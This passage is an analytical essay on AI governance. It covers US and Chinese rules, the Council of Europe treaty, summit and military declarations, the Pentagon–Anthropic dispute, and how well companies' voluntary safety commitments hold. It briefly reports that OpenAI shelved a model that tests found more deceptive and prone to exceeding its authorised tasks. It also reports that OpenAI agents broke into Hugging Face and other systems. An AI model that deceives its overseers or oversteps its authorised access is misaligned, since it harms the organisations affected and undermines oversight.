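Unlike most guidelines, this framework is required by a statute, so Carpenter's test, which judges an agency against its legislative purpose, can apply directly. Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and listed fairness and bias among the aspects of trustworthy AI that it should define. NIST can therefore remove the vocabulary of diversity programmes and still follow its instructions, as long as it still treats biased systems as a risk. Version 1.0 describes trustworthy systems as, among other things, "fair with their harmful biases managed", and a reader of its replacement should look first for an equivalent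 phrase.

In March 2026 NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) listed the revision among the agency's tasks under the plan. In August the agency's website still carried the original summary under a notice that a new version was in progress. NIST (2026) released a draft for public comment on 9 December, more than 16 months after the instruction. It has not yet adopted a final text, so the administration has so far changed the agency's agenda more than the guidance itself.

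But it has changed the name to "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" in the draft, because President Trump signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that "Super Intelligence" became the preferred term in federal documents. Trump called it "a much more accurate term", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). But developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so a bank manager responsible for an ordinary credit-scoring program could reasonably assume that a framework for superintelligence does not apply to it.

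The framework is voluntary, but other lawmakers borrow from it. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Federal edits made for political reasons could therefore change what a company in Texas has to do to qualify for that defence.

### "Woke AI" and federal purchasing

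On the day the plan appeared, Trump also signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

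The order gives examples of what the administration wanted to stop. In one, a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures because its developer had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. This fits Google's Gemini, which stopped producing pictures of people for a time in 2024 after a public outcry. Few historians would defend those pictures, and an agency that buys a model for research has good reason to refuse one that makes them. At the signing, Trump said more bluntly that the American people did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

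*Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, contrasts this with President Biden's earlier order on AI. Biden had warned that irresponsible use of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities", and wanted safeguards against unlawful discrimination. Trump said that such an emphasis on equity meant "the end of your [AI] development". His argument was about the AI race with China as well as ideology, and it was a poor one, because Biden's order was in force throughout 2024 and private investors still put far more money into American AI than into Chinese AI that year.

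The critics' best evidence is the order's wording. Its neutrality principle covers every ideology but names only DEI, which the order defines to include the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether past discrimination still affects who owns a house in Chicago is partly a factual question. If a housing official asked a model why ownership rates differ by race, a truthful answer would probably mention that lenders once refused mortgages in black districts. An official enforcing the definition strictly could object to that answer, even though the order's first principle seems to require it.

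The rule itself is less strict than the definition. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor could therefore sell a model with a political slant if it told users so. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing material such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Where practicable, it also avoids requiring them to reveal a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

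The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies and required them to let staff report answers that broke the principles. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mainly covers what vendors must disclose, but adds that an agency should be able to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) put the rules into effect for the department's contracts on 8 May.

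A vendor who loses a contract this way must also pay to remove the model, so it has a reason to prevent answers a political appointee might dislike, including accurate ones. The complaints agencies act on would show whether the guidance is neutral in practice. Neutral enforcement would mean acting on a report that a model flattered the president as readily as on a report that it lectured a user about privilege. If agencies pursue only the second kind, the government has inserted an ideology while claiming to remove one. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and a successor could apply the same process to different dogmas.

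Neither the order nor the NIST instruction looks much like capture by a company. An elected president announced both openly, and neither gave AI developers an obvious commercial benefit. They could still be a misuse of expert guidance for party purposes, since an election gives a president authority over policy but does not determine what causes a difference in home ownership. They are weak evidence about rivalry between states. One aim of the plan is for open American models "founded on American values" to become global standards, and people who want to win first reason this way. But removing a phrase about workforce diversity hardly brings a model to market sooner, and domestic politics explains the choice of targets better than competition with China does.

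### China's rules at home and abroad

The US Action Plan accused international bodies of proposing codes of conduct that did not fit American values, and said Chinese companies had influenced standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told NIST's centre for AI standards to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Three days after the US plan's release, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai.

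Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Pacific economies that autumn. The government said AI might otherwise become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Many poorer countries share that worry, as Gwagwa and Mollema's argument about imposed values suggests. The organisation could give them more of a voice, or it could let Beijing control the agenda. The outcome would depend more on the rules for who may propose texts and the order in which members vote on them than on the founding speech.

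One of the plan's principles is respect for national sovereignty. This may mean that a small country is free to reject rules that suit American or European companies. The Chinese government also takes it to mean that foreigners should not object to what Chinese law requires of a chatbot. Pluralists can support the first interpretation without accepting the second.

China's domestic rules show its priorities more clearly, because the government published a draft of its measures on generative AI in April 2023 and a final version in July. The draft required chatbots' output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final measures asked instead for effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability, and they exempted companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Both changes helped industry and also had sensible public reasons. Officials were willing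 to ease practical demands on developers but would not compromise on the party's authority, so they kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values" and the ban on inciting people to overturn the socialist system.

The same mixture appears in rules labelled "ethics". Measures on research ethics that took effect in December 2023 require a second panel of experts to review certain kinds of project, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger health or safety, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes. Most people would want the first kind reviewed. Reviewing the second kind might protect people from manipulation, but in a one-party state it can also prevent anyone except the government from using such algorithms to persuade the public. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments proposed more detailed ethics rules for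 AI, and an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving AI ethics norms.

The American purchasing order and the Chinese measures both use government power to influence what chatbots tell people about politics. The American order is much narrower. It covers only what the federal government buys, allows a slant if it is disclosed, and leaves companies free to sell any model to everyone else. A Chinese company cannot lawfully offer the public a chatbot that breaks the political rules. Still, American officials who test Chinese models for party doctrine while grading American ones for ideological dogma will need a definition of neutrality that Chinese critics could not use against them.

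### A treaty with two ways out

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. Parties must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but two of the treaty's provisions let them avoid much of this obligation.

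Under the first exemption, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. A separate clause excludes national defence from the treaty.

The defence clause is poor evidence that the AI race has corrupted ethics, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 already excluded defence from its work. The national security clause is more open to criticism, because it exempts more than secrecy can justify. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish how an intelligence service finds a spy, but the clause also frees the service from assessing whether its system confuses people with similar names, which it could do in private.

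The treaty also gives governments some discretion over how they apply it to private companies. They must apply it to their own authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. An early draft from the start of 2023 covered public and private actors alike. According to news reports during the negotiations, the United States wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies, and the European Commission resisted. The final wording lies between the two positions.

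This looks more like industrial policy than military rivalry, and it happened under Biden, whose administration took AI ethics more seriously than its successor. A government may have honest reasons for wanting flexibility, such as constitutional limits on what it can impose on private firms. But the wording gives less assurance to a person rejected by a private lender's system than to one rejected by a welfare office's, even though the harm may be the same.

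The negotiations also became less open. The news site Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the American delegation had persuaded the others to move the drafting into a group without campaign organisations, because it did not want outsiders to know its negotiating position. Diplomats often ask for privacy so they can make concessions, but here the privacy also makes it hard to find out whether any company asked for the second way out.

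### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Summit declarations are not binding, so their wording shows what governments are willing to support publicly. The summits' official names changed from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact."

| Summit | Emphasis of the declaration | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
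| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, but not the United States or the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access, development and economic benefit | More than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China |

At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced models. The Paris statement still listed safe and trustworthy AI as a priority, but among many others, including openness, the digital divide and the environment. The New Delhi declaration promoted "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, mainly through voluntary projects.

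The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which gives some support to the view that rivalry had pushed safety aside. The British government said that the statement did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. Counting both refusals as votes against safety would misrepresent at least one of them.

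The host also changed, from Britain to India, which had more reason to ask who would be able to afford AI, and a wider group of countries brought more varied interests. Pluralists could see the New Delhi text as a correction, since the Bletchley agenda came from a country with a large AI industry and was of little use to countries without reliable electricity. Both explanations are probably partly true. Wider access and strict testing do not conflict in principle, so a declaration could have kept the 2023 warning and added the concerns of 2026.

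The larger number of signatures in New Delhi is weak evidence of agreement, because the declaration required so little that a government could endorse it while rejecting its apparent purpose. The United States supported it even though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

Britain made a more concrete change three days after the Paris summit, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An institute with a limited budget has to set priorities, and other British regulators deal with discrimination. Still, the choice resembles Washington's, even though Britain's left-wing government had no quarrel with diversity programmes. Political hostility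 to "woke" AI therefore cannot be the only reason governments have made bias a lower priority.

### Declarations on military AI

Governments have written separate guidance for military uses of AI, which most treaties leave out. In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. The first version said that states should keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The version that the United States opened for other states to endorse that November did not include this sentence.

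The deletion removed the document's most specific promise, which concerned nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst. It doesn't by itself show that the American government had changed its mind. The United States had made the same commitment elsewhere, and negotiators may have dropped the sentence because other states would not sign a text that included it. In November 2024, Biden and Xi also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is not what one would expect if rivalry corrupts ethics.

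At a second series of conferences, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, support declined as the guidance became more detailed. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. About 60 supported a "blueprint for action" in Seoul the next year, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

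The A Coruña text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, testing, risk assessments and training, but it did not ban the weapons. Signatories were to share information about their national oversight only where national security allowed. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, so at least some countries that face serious military threats evidently did not regard these promises as dangerous. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments do not want to limit themselves while Russia and China are moving fast.

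The two leading powers accepted a vague text and then stayed out when it became more precise, which is the best support among the declarations for the view that rivalry weakens ethics. But some of the other 48 absentees have no prospect of competing with either power, so rivalry can't explain every refusal. Some governments prefer to negotiate at the United Nations, and others want a binding treaty instead of another declaration. A government may also follow strict internal rules without signing, or sign and do nothing.

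### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to make Anthropic remove limits the company had set on military use of its Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers. It kept two prohibitions in its contracts, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans".

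In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

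The government can argue that military officers answer to an elected president and to Congress, which funds the armed forces and writes the laws they must obey, while nobody elected Anthropic. A commander who depends on Anthropic's software also needs to know before an operation whether it will work, and cannot wait for the company to decide whether a particular mission counts as autonomous warfare. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a commentary on a conservative website, summarises the point as a right not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

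Anthropic replied that "lawful" did not settle the matter. In a public statement on the day of the refusal, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He added that the law allowed the government to buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life. If he is right about the law, "any lawful use" would permit something that many people would call mass surveillance. Both sides could agree that the remedy would then be for Congress to change the law, but a company need not sell a tool for such surveillance in the meantime.

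The argument that a supplier should not decide military policy is a strong reason to buy from another company, but less obviously a reason to label the supplier a security risk, which also keeps other contractors from building Claude into the department's systems. The government would answer that a contractor's system can fail in the same way as the department's own. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a risk. But every developer that updates its models has that ability, so the argument would also apply to a company that had accepted the Pentagon's terms, unless Anthropic's refusal made the difference.

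Hegseth made his determination five days after the refusal, which suggests that the refusal was important. Amodei said that officials had also threatened to use a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. It is odd to consider forcing a company to supply software that one is about to exclude as a danger, though the two threats were not strictly contradictory, since a product can be both useful and risky. The 180-day limit is weaker evidence, because removing software quickly from military systems could itself cause failures.

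Two courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic, which were made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk covered by the 2018 procurement law. Judge Henderson dissented.

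On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the department had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also warned that other American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

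In this dispute a state pressed a company to change its ethics rules, the reverse of the usual charge of capture. Anthropic kept its two limits, but other suppliers could see what might happen to them if they kept similar ones. The dispute fits the prediction that states will exempt defence and intelligence from ethical restrictions, since it concerned those uses. It fits the idea of winning first much less well. A government that cared above all about staying ahead of China would hesitate to deprive its forces of one of the best American models over two uses, unless it expected to need those uses soon or thought other suppliers could easily fill the gap.

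The appeals ruling may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only limit how the government may punish a refusal. The Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" in its next contract and give the work to a company that agrees.

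## Whether voluntary commitments hold when they become costly

Anthropic kept its two limits on military use in its dispute with the Pentagon, which shows that a company can keep a promise even when doing so is very costly. But companies usually weigh a commitment against a release date or a contract in private, so outsiders have to judge from what the companies publish and how they later reword it.

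### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous faults, to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to help people recognise AI-made images and sound. President Trump later revoked Biden's order on AI, but nobody cancelled these commitments.

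*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item required. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%.

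The scores on single items tell more about cost than the company averages do.

| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
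| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models can do, since this also advertises them. On the three items about protecting model weights from spies and disloyal staff, companies scored 17% on average, and 11 scored zero. This protection is expensive and customers can't see it, so the low scores are what one would expect if companies kept the less expensive promises first.

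But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep details of its security from thieves. Secrecy probably doesn't explain all the zeros, since at least one company published evidence for each of the security items. Companies also scored badly on rewarding outsiders who report faults, with an average of 34%. A reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that had one would want to publicise it.

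Some of the high scores are too generous. The commitment on labelling AI-made images and sound had the highest average, 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta got a point for protecting children through its work with two charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse.

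Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined two months later scored 45%. Both groups had over 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already closer to the first group's normal business. A company can score well by promising to do what it would have done anyway.

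### What the Seoul frameworks commit companies to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Keeping this promise could be very expensive. Each developer was to publish a safety framework explaining how it would meet these commitments.

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, then checked 12 of the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report scores from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. They acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young industry. But a company that copied the best of the other frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median,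 so immature science can't explain the whole shortfall.

These scores measure what companies promised, whereas Wang and colleagues tried to measure what companies did. The difference matters because a vague promise may never require a company to give anything up. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe". Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise and still launch on schedule.

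Few of the companies would have had anyone independent to object, either. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive in charge of risk.

Lawmakers have started to attach penalties to these documents. Under SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies more reason to keep their existing promises, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to remove specific promises from the next edition.

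### Promises that companies rewrote

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. It promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications. The pledge seems to have held for a time at some cost, though the principles may not have been the deciding reason for the withdrawal.

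In February 2025 Google removed the list of things it would not build from its AI principles, though it still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. In a post explaining the new version, Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead it. Google's public reason was rivalry between states, but the military market for AI was also growing. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

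OpenAI had already dropped its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on using its products to harm people or develop weapons. A spokesperson said that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", and that some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for a Pentagon research agency, fitted its mission. The wish for simpler principles could justify a shorter policy, but only the national security work explains why OpenAI removed this particular ban. By the end of 2024 it was working with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.

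Neither change is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because each company was amending its own text and didn't need to influence anyone else's. People who think democratic armies should have the best available AI will regard Google's second version as an improvement on its first. But the changes make a company's principles less useful for predicting what it will do. An engineer who joined Google in 2019 because of the weapons pledge had no way to hold the company to it.

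Revisions to safety frameworks are harder to judge, because companies have started to state in the frameworks when they may weaken their commitments. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note saying that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, it might lower its own safeguards, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival.

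In February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company held to one promise and loosened another within days, which is a reason not to sort companies into those that keep their word and those that don't.

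The reasoning behind these clauses is reasonable. If a reckless company has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a careful company that holds back a similar model prevents little harm and loses customers. But every company can reason this way about every other. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards collectively. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the danger already on the market, ten releases could raise that danger to about 2.6 times its original level, even though each release changes it only slightly.

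### Why one company's promise depends on another's

An example with invented numbers shows when a voluntary commitment holds. Two companies have each promised to spend three months testing a model before launching it. The table gives one company's profit, in millions of dollars, in two cases. In the first, an ordinary launch, customers value a tested model, so a company that skips the tests gains some sales and loses some trust. In the second, a very large customer will sign with whichever company launches first.

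| Result for one company | Ordinary launch | Large contract at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 100 | 100 |
| It breaks the promise, its rival keeps it | 80 | 130 |
| It keeps the promise, its rival breaks it | 0 | 0 |
| Both break the promise | 40 | 40 |

In an ordinary launch, each company does best to keep the promise if its rival keeps it (100 against 80) and to break it if its rival breaks it (40 against nothing). If a company thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will keep the promise, keeping its own is worth 60 on average and breaking it is worth 64, so it breaks the promise. It does better to keep the promise only if it puts that chance above two-thirds. Two companies that would both rather test can therefore end up not testing, only because neither is confident enough that the other will.

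An audit can solve this problem without any penalty. If a trustworthy auditor's report raises each company's confidence in the other to 90%, keeping the promise is worth 90 and breaking it 76. But this works only if the report reaches the rival or someone the rival believes.

When a large contract is at stake, a company earns more by breaking its promise, even if it is confident that its rival will keep the same promise. The gain is $30 million if the rival keeps it and $40 million if the rival doesn't. A penalty of more than $40 million would make keeping the promise the better choice in both cases, provided that inspectors caught every breach. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million. A single California fine of $1 million would be too small to change the company's decision.

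Both companies would still earn more if both kept the promise than if both broke it, so each has a selfish reason to want a penalty that applies equally to both. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law while weakening its own promises, and critics are wrong to treat that combination as proof of hypocrisy.

Real companies compete over repeated launches, so fear of retaliation may make them keep a promise they would break in a single round. Promises are harder to sustain with more competitors. If one defector is enough to take the customers, and each of five rivals is independently 90% likely to keep the promise, the chance that all five do is only 59%, which is below the two-thirds that each company needs in an ordinary launch.

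### A release that OpenAI cancelled

The best evidence that a company will accept a cost without being forced to came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. No American law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and its competitors had not agreed to wait.

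The decision is a weaker test of voluntary commitments than it looks, because delaying also served OpenAI's interests. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI was already in trouble because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. Another intrusion, after a launch that its own testers had warned against, would have been very expensive in court. The delay was also short, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

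OpenAI seems to have behaved differently a few months earlier. *The New York Times* reported that employees had warned managers, well before the Hugging Face intrusion, that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that managers told them the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If both reports are right, OpenAI put its schedule first in the earlier case but gave testing priority in the later one. Public embarrassment may have done more than the written standard to change the result, by making the standard more damaging to break. Written standards are still useful, since employees and journalists need something to compare a decision with.

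### The White House document of September 2026

The intrusions also led to new commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

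- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team with the power to check that these controls work and to correct any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives everyone's reports.

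The reports go to the company's own directors. Mark Zuckerberg confirmed this to reporters, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a sanction. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not name any. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

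Under this arrangement, OpenAI's directors in the example above would learn whether OpenAI's controls work, but Google's would not. Each company would still have to guess what the other was doing, so the audits would lack what makes them useful to the two companies. Publishing a short summary of each auditor's findings would partly fix this without requiring a company to reveal how it protects its models.

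The arrangement could also help because directors who receive a written warning can't later plead ignorance, and American shareholders sometimes sue directors who ignored one. A public promise may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. However, Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

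The document at first had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some in early December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The commitments remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

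These dates make the promises easier to check than those of 2023, because a journalist can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. They are less useful for judging quality. The auditor may arrive a month before the company has standards to audit against, and because the standards will be the company's own, a company with lax ones could pass an honest audit.

People disagree about whether the document is a step towards law or a replacement for it. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks greeted it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The text mentions future "laws or regulations". According to Görgen, Amodei had also taken suggestions for a bill on catastrophic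 risks to the Senate majority leader the day before, which suggests he did not want the document to make a law unnecessary.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Whatever the signatories intended, politicians would be repurposing the accord if they cited it as a reason to reject bills like the one Amodei discussed.

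### The Dumfries House Principles

Ten further principles appeared on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions of international affairs, then developed the text with them in confidential talks. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles as holding that AI is an essential engine of human progress but must serve people and the environment, that caution at the frontier is common sense, that power over the technology should be accountable, and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Others concern education, fulfilling work, and fair shares of the benefits and burdens.

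The Dumfries House Principles on AI have no means of enforcement. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to set out values and limits against which people can judge their choices. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) adds that the principles carry no penalties and that no body checks whether companies follow them.

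It is unclear who has promised what. The foundation names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as employers of people who took part, but does not call them signatories. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, said that "we welcome" the principles. But Thesis9 says the companies put their names to the principles. A company accused of breaking a principle could therefore answer that it had only helped to discuss it.

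The wording of the principles is also loose. One principle is that "human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports this as a requirement that humans always be in control of the technology. But accountability is different from control, and a company would find it much cheaper to provide. If an AI system shut down a hospital's power supply, somebody could be accountable afterwards without having been able to stop it.

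Some of the detail is more demanding. Thesis9 reports that each principle has "practical implications". One is that when AI helps to make a major decision about someone's health, schooling, security or legal case, that person should be able to appeal to a human. An insurer or a welfare office would have to pay trained staff to hear those appeals, which makes this a useful test of whether the text changes what anyone does. However, most of the cost would fall on the organisations that use AI, and the companies named are mainly ones that develop or supply it.

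The King acknowledged that the drafting had involved robust debate and some disagreement. Since the talks were confidential, outsiders can't see who disagreed about what, or whether an earlier draft contained stronger commitments for the companies. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the companies captured the process.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the principles but said companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happens. Defenders of soft law can reply that the EU's human oversight principle later became a legal duty. Something similar could happen to these principles, because Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on international limits for AI.

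### A standards body run by three developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have meanwhile been planning their own organisation, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Görgen, summarising news reports on 1 October 2026, wrote that the companies' representatives had been meeting since July and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create it without the government. It was not yet known whether the White House agreement would absorb the new body or exist alongside it.

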